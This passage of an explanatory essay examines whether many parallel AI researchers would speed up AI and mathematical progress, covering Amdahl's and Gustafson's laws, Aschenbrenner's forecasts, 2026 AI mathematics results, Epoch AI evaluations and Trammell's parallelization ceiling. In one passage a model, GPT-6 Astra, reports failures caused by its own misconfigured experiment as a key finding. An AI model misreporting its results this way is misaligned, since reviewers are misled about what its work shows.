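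Faster and better researchers could still reduce the waiting. They could choose more informative experiments, get the same answer from a smaller model, or stop a run once its result is clear, all of which Kokotajlo and Lifland counted in their estimates. These gains come from needing fewer or shorter runs, so their size depends on how much current experimentation is avoidable rather than on serial speed.

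Even a small amount of unavoidable waiting greatly reduces the speedup. In the earlier table, 30 times as many workers at 30 times human speed finished the fixed job 698 times as fast, assuming that all of the undividable 1% was thinking. If half of that 1% is waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, the speedup falls to 160, and no increase in the speed or number of workers can raise it above 200.

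The hypothetical laboratory project from the previous section took twelve months. Extra workers could not shorten three of those months, so the project's speedup had a ceiling of four. If all three months are spent reasoning, workers who think 30 times as fast finish that reasoning in three days, and the ceiling rises to 120. If one month is spent reasoning and the other two are spent waiting for training runs, the reasoning shrinks to a day but the waiting still takes two months, so the ceiling rises to just under six.

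## The view that more workers take on more research in the same time

The ceiling of just under six applies to one project of fixed size. The more optimistic view of parallel AI labor starts from the additional research a larger laboratory could take on.

### Work that laboratories leave undone

Laboratories usually leave many questions they care about unanswered, so there is more research for extra workers to do. Suppose a team has a new training method with ten components. To learn which ones matter, it runs ablations, which are experiments that remove a component and measure how much worse the system gets. Removing one component at a time takes ten runs. Testing every combination takes 1,024 runs and would also reveal components that help only in pairs. A small team does only the ten runs, but a team with a hundred times as many workers and chips could do all 1,024 in about the same time.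 With still more capacity, the larger team could also pursue methods that the small team rejected on a hunch and questions that the small team never had time for.

Mathematics has a large backlog of open problems. Left to Solve, a website that offers them to AI agents, listed 57,410 when 75 agents were working on 71 of the problems. Thousands more agents could join without running out of problems.

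Gustafson considered fixed workloads artificial because, in his view, nobody runs the same problem on different numbers of processors "except when doing academic research." He argued that "speedup should be measured by scaling the problem to the number of processors." Few writers on automated research seem to cite Gustafson's law by name, although their opponents do cite Amdahl's. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a related argument when they objected to treating the list of research tasks as fixed.

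The argument assumes that the added work is worth doing, that workers can do it in parallel, and that the indivisible part of the job doesn't grow with the number of workers. The Sandia simulations met all three conditions, because engineers wanted finer grids, each processor could work on its own patch, and loading and startup took about as long as before. Whether research meets these conditions may vary by field.

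### From a millionfold workforce to a decade in a year

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), he predicted that a leading AI company would go from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated ones. They could then make a decade of algorithmic progress (better methods that get the same performance from less computing) in a year or less. He estimated that these methods were improving about threefold a year, which makes a decade of progress a 100,000-fold gain.

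He first argues that automated researchers would do more work in the same time. They would read the whole literature, check every line of code and run huge numbers of small experiments. He projects that a company could soon train 100,000 models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a year just to test ideas.

Doing more work in a year does not by itself bring a given result sooner. Aschenbrenner linked the two through computing power, which would not grow with the workforce. He expected automated researchers to need fewer runs, partly because they would plan better, as Kokotajlo and Lifland also argued, and partly because they would learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that careful planning could cut the computing that most projects need by a factor of three to ten. Researchers could then make more improvements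 each year with the same chips, so their methods would reach a given level of efficiency earlier.

He expected a million times as much research effort to make progress only ten times faster, and called this estimate conservative. If each doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, that proportion is about 12%. Even a skeptic who believed that a tenth of AI research cannot be divided among workers could accept the tenfold figure, because it is the maximum speedup Amdahl's law allows for that fraction.

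He also allowed for several bottlenecks. He thought the most important was computing power for experiments, which led him to rule out a millionfold speedup. He expected the last few skills of a human researcher to be hard to automate, which might delay the full effect by a couple of years. In his slower scenario, research would go 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and at least ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029. Because large training runs take months, he suggested that a company would do only a handful during the critical year, or could use a tenfold gain in efficiency to finish a run in days. He accepted that ideas get harder to find and that efficiency has a physical limit, but thought neither would prevent the first large burst of progress.

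Aschenbrenner found a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, compared with perhaps a thousand people on the relevant teams inside companies, yet the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had not worked on large language models until recently. He said those who did lacked the companies' detailed knowledge, so they often compared their ideas with badly tuned systems and nobody could tell whether the ideas were improvements.

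Both explanations describe a large group of extra researchers who added little to frontier progress. Aschenbrenner's reply gives a reason to expect more from copies of a company's own AI researchers, since the copies would know which problems matter and how the company's systems work. It is a weaker answer to Bradbury's point about computing, because the copies would have to share the company's existing chips.

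The number of workers he predicted no longer looks implausibly high. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that up to 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide. That upper bound assumes the agents run on cheap models, and it covers every use of AI, so it is far from showing that one company could run 100 million excellent researchers.

### Mathematics and software proofs in 2026

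The best evidence that AI has raised research throughput comes from mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, during a wave of solutions by AI systems and by people with heavy AI help. The previous record was four in a year, so the new pace was sixteen times as high. More of them were solved in those six months than from 1992 to 2025.

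Counterexamples don't explain the surge, although finding one can be easier than proving a general theorem. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Formal software verification, or proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, has also sped up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. People spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, but that proof covered far more of the program's behavior than a typical security property does, so multiplying 20 years by 123 would greatly exaggerate the labor Claude saved.

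These projects suit the scaled view well. Programmers want secure libraries, a proof about one library rarely has to wait for a proof about another, and a computer can check each proof.

Neither the mathematics count nor the library project shows how much of the gain came from having more workers, because the models had also become more capable. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives an idea of how much a better model can contribute. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast without any increase in their number.

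OpenAI's large release of mathematics on October 6, 2026 makes it easier to separate the two causes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. By its count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, too little to run the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

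If failed attempts also took three hours, a single agent working through all 4,000 problems in turn would have needed 12,000 hours, or about sixteen months, while 4,000 agents could have finished in three hours. Both cases use the same model, so the whole difference comes from parallel labor. Extra agents working on other problems do not shorten the three hours that any one solution takes. The model's ability explains why a single agent could solve such a problem at all.

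This calculation supports a large gain in throughput when problems are independent and one agent can handle each. The most striking result in the release did not fit that pattern. It was a 199-page proof of a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for that proof, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

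### Whether the added work is worth doing

Mathematicians had already identified the problems that OpenAI posed, so their value is less in doubt. Even so, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed the complaint, comparing it to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested proofs of all his strange identities.

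The value of each additional result could still fall as the number of agents rises. The 372 problems included 90 of the 500 that AI systems rate as the most important in mathematics. A laboratory that had attempted all 500 would have to move on to less important problems, even though its throughput could keep rising in proportion to its workforce.

AI research has no comparable list of agreed problems, so agents also have to come up with ideas worth testing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability. Epoch AI asked recent models to discover a new training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

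These early results use a single human technique for comparison, so they provide little evidence about how agents would do on other problems. But they show that a large amount of experimentation can produce little progress when the ideas are weak. A thousand agents testing similar ideas would do a thousand times as much work as one agent without getting much closer to a better training method.

### Choosing, checking and combining results

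Some steps in research may take longer as the number of workers grows, unlike loading and startup at Sandia, because somebody has to check the workers' results, decide which ones matter and combine them.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work suggest that AI output still needs a lot of human checking and correction. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models against Epoch's standards for its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it, and a person still had to find and fix each mistake.

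Such review can take a long time, as a mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it. Discovering the error would have required checking the experiment's settings.

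Epoch repeated the tests with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This last weakness matters most for a large workforce, because someone else has to find the main result buried in each of a thousand reports.

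A small amount of review per result can remove most of the gain from extra workers. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory again expands the nine months of divisible work in its twelve-month project in proportion to its workforce, but one fixed team now has to review all of that work. Reviewing each result takes 1% as long as producing it.

| Growth in workforce | Scaled speedup without review | Scaled speedup with 1% review | Calendar time with review |
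|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.8 | 7.3 | 13 months |
| 100-fold | 75 | 43 | 21 months |
| 1,000-fold | 750 | 89 | 8.5 years |
| 10,000-fold | 7,500 | 99.7 | 76 years |

With a review burden of 1%, the scaled speedup can never exceed 101. The ceiling returns because the work that can't be divided now grows in proportion to everything else. Rather than wait 76 years for its reviewers, a laboratory would leave most of the results unread or find a faster way to review them.

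Better models can reduce the burden of review. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Cutting review from 1% of the work to 0.1% would raise the laboratory's ceiling from 101 to 1,001.

In some fields, computers can do much of the checking. Left to Solve accepts or rejects proofs using Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, and many computers can verify different proofs at once. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but this can be quick. The formal statement of the 199-page result is nine lines long. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean proofs. Mistakes also surfaced quickly across the whole release, with OpenAI withdrawing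 three proofs and repairing another fourteen within four days.

Choosing the most promising result is harder to automate than checking a proof, but many workers can share the task. AI judges could compare a thousand results in pairs, keep the better of each pair and repeat. About ten rounds would leave one winner, and a million results would take only about twenty rounds. If each round lasted a day, choosing among a thousand results would add ten days to the laboratory's year, and its scaled speedup would stay close to 750.

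This method needs very reliable judges. If a judge picks the better of two results 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the best of a thousand results has only a 35% chance of winning all ten rounds. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias would make the judges' errors far from independent, and repeating a comparison with more copies of the same model would not correct it.

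Combining results can also take more work as their number grows. OpenAI's 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results in the same release, so anyone checking it must check those too. Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 papers once they understood them. The number of mathematicians who can absorb the ideas limits how quickly those ideas lead to further work, unless people hand that task to AI models too.

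## The view that returns diminish and the ceiling can move

Many mathematical forecasts of an intelligence explosion use an equation from growth economics for how much faster technology improves when more people work on it. In this equation, each extra researcher usually helps less than the one before, but always helps some. In July 2026 Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposed adding a ceiling that rises as people find better ways to divide research among many workers.

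### The standard research equation

The equation gives the growth rate of technology, or the percentage by which it improves in a given time:

growth rate = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI software, doubling A might mean that the same chips do twice as much useful work. R is the amount of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If R stays fixed, each doubling of A divides A's growth rate by 2^β.

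The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), is the power to which the number of researchers is raised to get the rate of progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.4, they make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

The usual reason for a λ below 1 is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains this by comparing research with ordinary production. A manufacturer who doubles her workers, machines and land can at least double her output, because she can do everything twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one.

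Researchers duplicate more of each other's work as the workforce grows. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will try 9.6 different ideas on average, a hundred will try 63, and a thousand will try nearly all of them. Going from ten researchers to a hundred multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, a λ of 0.82. Going from a hundred to a thousand multiplies it by only 1.6, a λ of 0.2. An exponent measured on a small workforce can therefore be much too high for a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests another reason. A growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving later recruits with tasks that are harder to divide.

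Small differences in λ matter when the workforce grows a lot. The automated company in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment has fifty times as many researchers as the ordinary one. With λ at 0.4, this multiplies the rate of progress by 50^0.4, or about 4.8.

### Estimates of the exponent

The next table compares five values of λ. The top two are converted from forecasts in earlier sections. Aschenbrenner expected a million times the research effort to make progress ten times faster, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that thirty times as many AI workers would make it three times faster. Both forecasts allow for a shortage of chips as well as duplicated effort, which helps explain why their exponents are so low.

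| Basis for the value | λ | Rate of progress with 50 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 0.17 | 1.9 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess | 0.32 | 3.5 times |
| A severe penalty, for illustration | 0.4 | 4.8 times |
| An assumption for the whole US economy | 0.75 | 19 times |
| Average estimate for three fields of AI research | 1.40 | 239 times |

The figure of 0.75 comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it rather than measuring it in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. For the period from 1930 to 2015, they estimated β at 3.1 with λ set to 1, and at 2.4 with λ set to 0.75. The ratio of λ to β hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.31.

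Data from periods of steady growth can be used to estimate little more than the ratio λ/β. If the level of technology, A, grows at a constant rate, then R^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant, where R is the number of researchers. This means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so the historical growth rates of R and A are enough to calculate λ/β but not λ itself. A sudden, large change in the number of researchers would be much more informative, but there have been few.

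Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*) took the average of 1.40 from central estimates for three fields by Ho and Whitfill (2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Taken literally, it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of stepping on toes. Researchers could in principle help one another this much by specializing, but problems with the data could also produce such a high figure.

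Ho and Whitfill are wary of their data. Counts of published papers leave out ideas from other fields, and counts of a laboratory's staff leave out what it learns from outside. If the uncounted work grew faster than the counted work, the estimate gives the counted researchers too much credit. Computing power also grew throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on it. Some advances, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, give large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but small gains when they use little.

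Nobody knows even roughly what λ is for AI research at present staffing. A workforce fifty times as large might double the rate of progress or multiply it by more than fifty.

### An equation without a ceiling

For any λ above zero, R^λ grows without limit as R increases, so under this equation enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Neither Amdahl's law nor Gustafson's law allows this for a fixed job. The table compares all three.

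| Growth in workforce | Amdahl's fixed-size speedup (s = 10%) | Rate of progress in the standard equation (λ = 0.4) | Gustafson's scaled speedup (s' = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.3 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 9.9 | 16 | 900 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10.0 | 251 | 900,000 |

With ten times the workforce, the standard equation gives the smallest speedup of the three. By a thousand times, its estimate has passed Amdahl's ceiling and is still rising, though far more slowly than Gustafson's. Gustafson's figures also apply to a larger job, whereas the standard equation implies that technology reaches any given level sooner. A laboratory that had only ever grown tenfold could easily confuse a low λ with a hard limit.

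Chan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster. In these models, infinite labor would also produce infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns take the same form at every scale in the standard models, so they can never stop progress by themselves.

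Some forecasters add a different kind of limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include a maximum software quality, the best that any algorithm could do with a given amount of computing. Progress slows as software approaches this maximum, but the maximum does not limit how quickly an enormous workforce could improve software at the start.

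### Eth and Davidson's argument about returns

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to argue that AI progress could keep accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Such acceleration, driven by AI improving AI software, is called a software intelligence explosion. Once AI systems do all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

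Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. The next table shows three doublings. In the "fizzle", each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, and in the "explosion" it requires 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
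|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling required exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential. In the explosion, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to take effect long before then.

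Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the standard equation, r equals λ/β. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that the definition uses cumulative research because technology builds on all past work, so doubling the workforce overnight does not double the level of technology overnight.

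The ratio is also why AI software looks more promising than the economy as a whole. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, the economy needs about nine times as many researchers to maintain the same growth rate after each doubling of technology. By the averages in Chan and colleagues' article (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), AI software needs only 1.65 times as many. If doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce, the workforce grows by more than the required amount.

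Eth and Davidson's strongest evidence for r came from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other algorithms were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate because these figures omit many improvements in what AI can do, then lowered it because researchers had benefited from a growing supply of chips. They ended with a range of about 0.5 to 2.

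Later estimates still don't settle whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. Davidson and colleagues put it at about 50%. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% range extends below 1 in two of those fields.

An estimate of r based on past numbers of human researchers already includes the duplicated effort among them, so reducing r again for duplication would count it twice. But for a given r, λ still determines how strongly progress accelerates. The averages in Chan and colleagues' article give an r of about 1.39, and with those values the growth rate becomes ten times as high after 8.5 doublings of software quality, a 370-fold improvement. If λ were 0.4 and r were still 1.39, the same acceleration would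 take about 30 doublings, or a billionfold improvement.

### Parallelization technology

Trammell's objection to the standard equation begins with a factory that makes robots, whose owners want to double its productivity. Even if they hire as many of today's engineers as they like, with today's tools, they cannot do this in the next ten minutes. The engineers have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one they would have to wait between rounds, however many of them there were.

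He calls the missing ingredient parallelization technology, his term for the tools and methods that let more research effort be divided, coordinated and recombined at once. The simulator is one example. Another is Anthropic's agent teams, software that coordinates many AI agents so that a single project can make use of more computing at the same time. Trammell proposes that technology depends on the scarcer of two things:

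effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and parallelization technology

Raw input is the research effort available. Parallelization technology, measured in the same units, is the most effort that current tools can put to use. Adding researchers helps as much as in the standard equation up to that level, but more researchers add nothing beyond it until the tools improve.

In the field with 100 promising ideas, for example, 100 researchers who choose at random test only about 63. If they share a list and each takes a different idea, they test all 100. But 1,000 researchers with the same list also test only 100. To use the other 900 researchers, the field needs to generate more ideas worth testing or divide the existing ones into smaller pieces.

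Trammell sees two sources of the ceiling in AI research. Training runs and other experiments contain computations that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but cannot shorten each one. AI researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results, divide themselves sensibly among promising directions and combine their findings. He argues that a laboratory with many more chips could not skip this coordination by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store.

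He thinks that parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough in the past for a shortage of researchers to be the main constraint. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but if it is right, historical data contain almost no information about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. The data used to estimate r would look the same whether the ceiling was just above the present workforce or a million times higher.

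### Three cases for an explosion

Automated research could increase the number of researchers very quickly, so it would matter how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the ceiling never limits research and the conventional forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

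Eth and Davidson's toy explosion can show all three. Each doubling of efficiency still doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run and requires 1.5 times as many papers as the previous one. But here the laboratory starts at the ceiling, so it can use only as many researchers as its parallelization technology allows. The rising number of papers represents the advancing frontier. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Trammell.

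| Growth of the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Months for the first three doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Explosion, infinite after 8 months |
| 1.6 times | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | Slower explosion, infinite after 32 months |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 times | 2, 2.5, 3.1 | Fizzle |

In every row, the raw workforce grows equally fast with each doubling and ideas get harder to find at the same rate, so r is the same. An analyst who estimated r perfectly would predict an explosion in all four rows. The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases but follows from the same reasoning, because a ceiling that rises more slowly than research gets harder will slow progress.

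Estimates of r are still useful in Trammell's model. If r is below 1, software progress on fixed inputs does not explode, whatever happens to parallelization technology. If r is above 1, an explosion is possible but no longer guaranteed. It also depends on how much AI progress raises the ceiling, which hardly anybody has studied. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to see where extra agents stop helping.

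### The jump when AI workers replace people

Trammell also gives a reason for the ceiling to start very high. A new human researcher needs years of education and then months to learn how a laboratory works. A new AI worker can start with the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the same working context as its colleagues, and they can all share code, experiment logs and results in machine-readable form. Switching from people to AI workers could therefore cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

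A jump of this kind could delay reaching the ceiling for a long time. Suppose it leaves room for a thousand times as many AI workers as a laboratory can run at first. If each doubling of software efficiency doubles the workforce and multiplies the ceiling by 1.5, the workforce reaches the ceiling after 24 doublings, when the software is about 17 million times as efficient as at the start. If the jump leaves room for only ten times as many workers, the workforce reaches the ceiling after eight doublings, when the software is 256 times as efficient.

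Davidson and Houlden guess that, after full automation, software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before it reaches fundamental limits. A thousandfold jump might therefore postpone the ceiling until software is nearly as good as it can get, or progress might still hit the ceiling with most of the possible improvement ahead. Trammell is right that a large jump differs from having no ceiling, but the difference matters little in practice if the explosion runs out of possible improvements before reaching the ceiling.

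The jump also applies mainly to coordination. Shared logs let a thousand AI workers learn the result of an experiment as soon as it finishes, but they do not speed up the experiment. If waiting for experiments sets the ceiling, better coordination may barely raise it.

### Gains that do not depend on numbers

Trammell says that automation will probably still produce a technological explosion, and he lists several ways it could speed up research without adding workers. For example, AI researchers might develop better judgment about what to try, and do so far faster than people. This avoids the ceiling because a laboratory that chooses better experiments needs fewer rounds of them. In a related point about r, Chan and colleagues say that counting an improvement in ability as merely more workers could understate its effect, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace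 one genius.

AI workers also won't leave a laboratory to start a competitor, as people often do. Some models of economic growth imply that technology would advance considerably faster without such departures.

Another gain could come from variety in how AIs think. Trammell considers the shared biases of AI copies a severe limitation at present. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But neural networks are far easier to change than human brains, so he expects AI teams could eventually think in more varied ways than human teams of the same size. More variety would reduce duplication and raise λ. Until developers achieve it, λ for a workforce of copies could be lower than any estimate from human researchers.

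AI workers might eventually also share their internal states directly. People compress what they know into words, and today's AI agents mostly do the same. Direct sharing could convey much more detail about what a worker has tried and why, which would make it easier to plan work without overlap. This could remove most of the coordination ceiling, but experiments that have to happen in sequence would still set a ceiling.

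The closest thing to a response from Eth and Davidson is an article by Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include both of them. It appeared two months after Trammell's paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Chan and colleagues cite that paper when they acknowledge that the usual models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labor, and they list the difficulty of dividing up valuable research as one cause of diminishing returns. They still conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. They base this conclusion on estimates of r from human workforces. Trammell's argument does not challenge those estimates, but it implies that they are not enough to support the conclusion.

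Davidson has also studied a different bottleneck, the tasks AI cannot yet do. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that these tasks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise has a ceiling that rises as better AI takes over more kinds of task, although AI never takes over all of them. In both papers, as in Trammell's work, the outcome depends on how quickly a constraint loosens. But automating every task would not remove Trammell's ceiling, because a fully automated workforce would still have to divide its work.

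Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering generation time, the time it takes AI to build its successor. He thinks this time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation is better than the last by a constant factor, progress accelerates while generations get shorter and becomes only exponential once they stop getting shorter. Ord concludes that growth toward infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

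### How the moving ceiling joins the two laws

Trammell's model behaves like Amdahl's law at any one moment and can behave more like Gustafson's over a longer period. Today's tools leave some work that nobody can divide, which limits what additional researchers can contribute. If the tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, new researchers remain useful, as the extra processors did at Sandia.

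In Amdahl's terms, better parallelization technology reduces the serial fraction s. Extra workers could not shorten three of the twelve months in the hypothetical laboratory project, which limited its speedup to four. Suppose two of those three months are spent testing designs one after another, and the laboratory then builds a simulator that can test them all at once. Only one month still can't be divided among workers, so the ceiling rises from four to twelve. With a thousand times the workforce, the actual speedup rises from just under 4 to 11.9.

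Trammell's model does not match Amdahl's law exactly. In Amdahl's formula, each extra worker shortens the job slightly, however close the speedup is to the ceiling, whereas in Trammell's model extra workers add nothing once there are more than the tools can handle. Real research probably lies somewhere between the two, and the difference matters most for a laboratory whose workforce is already near the limit.

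Gustafson's route around the ceiling was also easier, because the engineers at Sandia could keep more processors busy by choosing a finer grid, without having to invent anything first. A research laboratory can sometimes do the same by taking on more independent problems, as OpenAI did with its list of 4,000. When all the researchers are working toward one goal, such as a better AI model, raising the ceiling may require new methods of dividing the work. Finding those methods is itself a research problem, and Trammell points out that it is subject to the same limits as any other.

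The standard equation and Trammell's version also combine all progress into a single quantity, A. A laboratory could double A through thousands of small improvements while a particular breakthrough took as long as ever, so a high ceiling on total progress does not guarantee that any one result will arrive sooner.

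## Whether exploring more directions brings a particular breakthrough sooner

A laboratory with a hundred times as many workers can explore many more directions at once. How much sooner it reaches a particular breakthrough depends partly on luck and partly on delays that even good luck cannot shorten.

### A fixed delay and a lucky search

Suppose a breakthrough needs a delay of d years that nobody can shorten, such as a long final trial, and a search whose length depends on luck. In every week of searching, each worker has the same small chance of finding the answer. If one worker finds answers at a rate of μ (mu) per year, the search takes that worker 1/μ years on average. N independent workers have N times the rate between them, so the first success comes after an average of 1/(Nμ) years:

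expected wait = d + 1/(Nμ)

The probability that one worker is still searching after t years is e^(−μt). The probability that all N are still searching is that probability raised to the Nth power, e^(−Nμt), which is also the probability that a single worker N times as fast is still searching.

If the delay is two years and one worker would need eight years on average to complete the search, the breakthrough takes one worker 10 years on average, ten workers 2.8 years and a hundred workers 2.08 years. The first nine extra workers save more than seven years, while the next ninety save less than nine months. No number of workers can reduce the total below two years.

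These speedups follow Amdahl's law exactly. The delay makes up a fifth of the one-worker wait, so s is 0.2 and the ceiling is five. The ceiling is much higher for a breakthrough that is nearly all search. With the same eight-year search and a delay of one month, it is 97.

In the model, a worker who has searched for five years is no closer to success than one who has just started. Working through a list of candidates is different, because each failure rules one out. Suppose one worker would need 16 years to test a whole list, and so finds the answer after eight years on average. A hundred workers who divide the list find it after about a month. If they don't coordinate, and each goes through the whole list in a random order, the first success takes about two months, which is twice as long but still far faster than one worker.

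### Measured speedups of random search

Computer scientists have tested the formula on programs that search at random. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) derives it for programs that take an unpredictable time but return only correct answers. The researchers ran one such program on a single processor about 650 times for each of three puzzles. They used the spread of running times to predict how much sooner the fastest of many independent copies would finish, then ran the copies to test the prediction.

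| Puzzle | Shortest run, as a share of the average | Predicted speedup, 256 processors | Measured speedup | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square, 200 by 200 | 1.4% | 40 | 45 | 72 |
| Series of 700 notes with no repeated interval | 1.1% | 67 | 48 | 91 |
| Costas array, a pattern used in sonar and radar | 0.2% | 256 | 290 | None |

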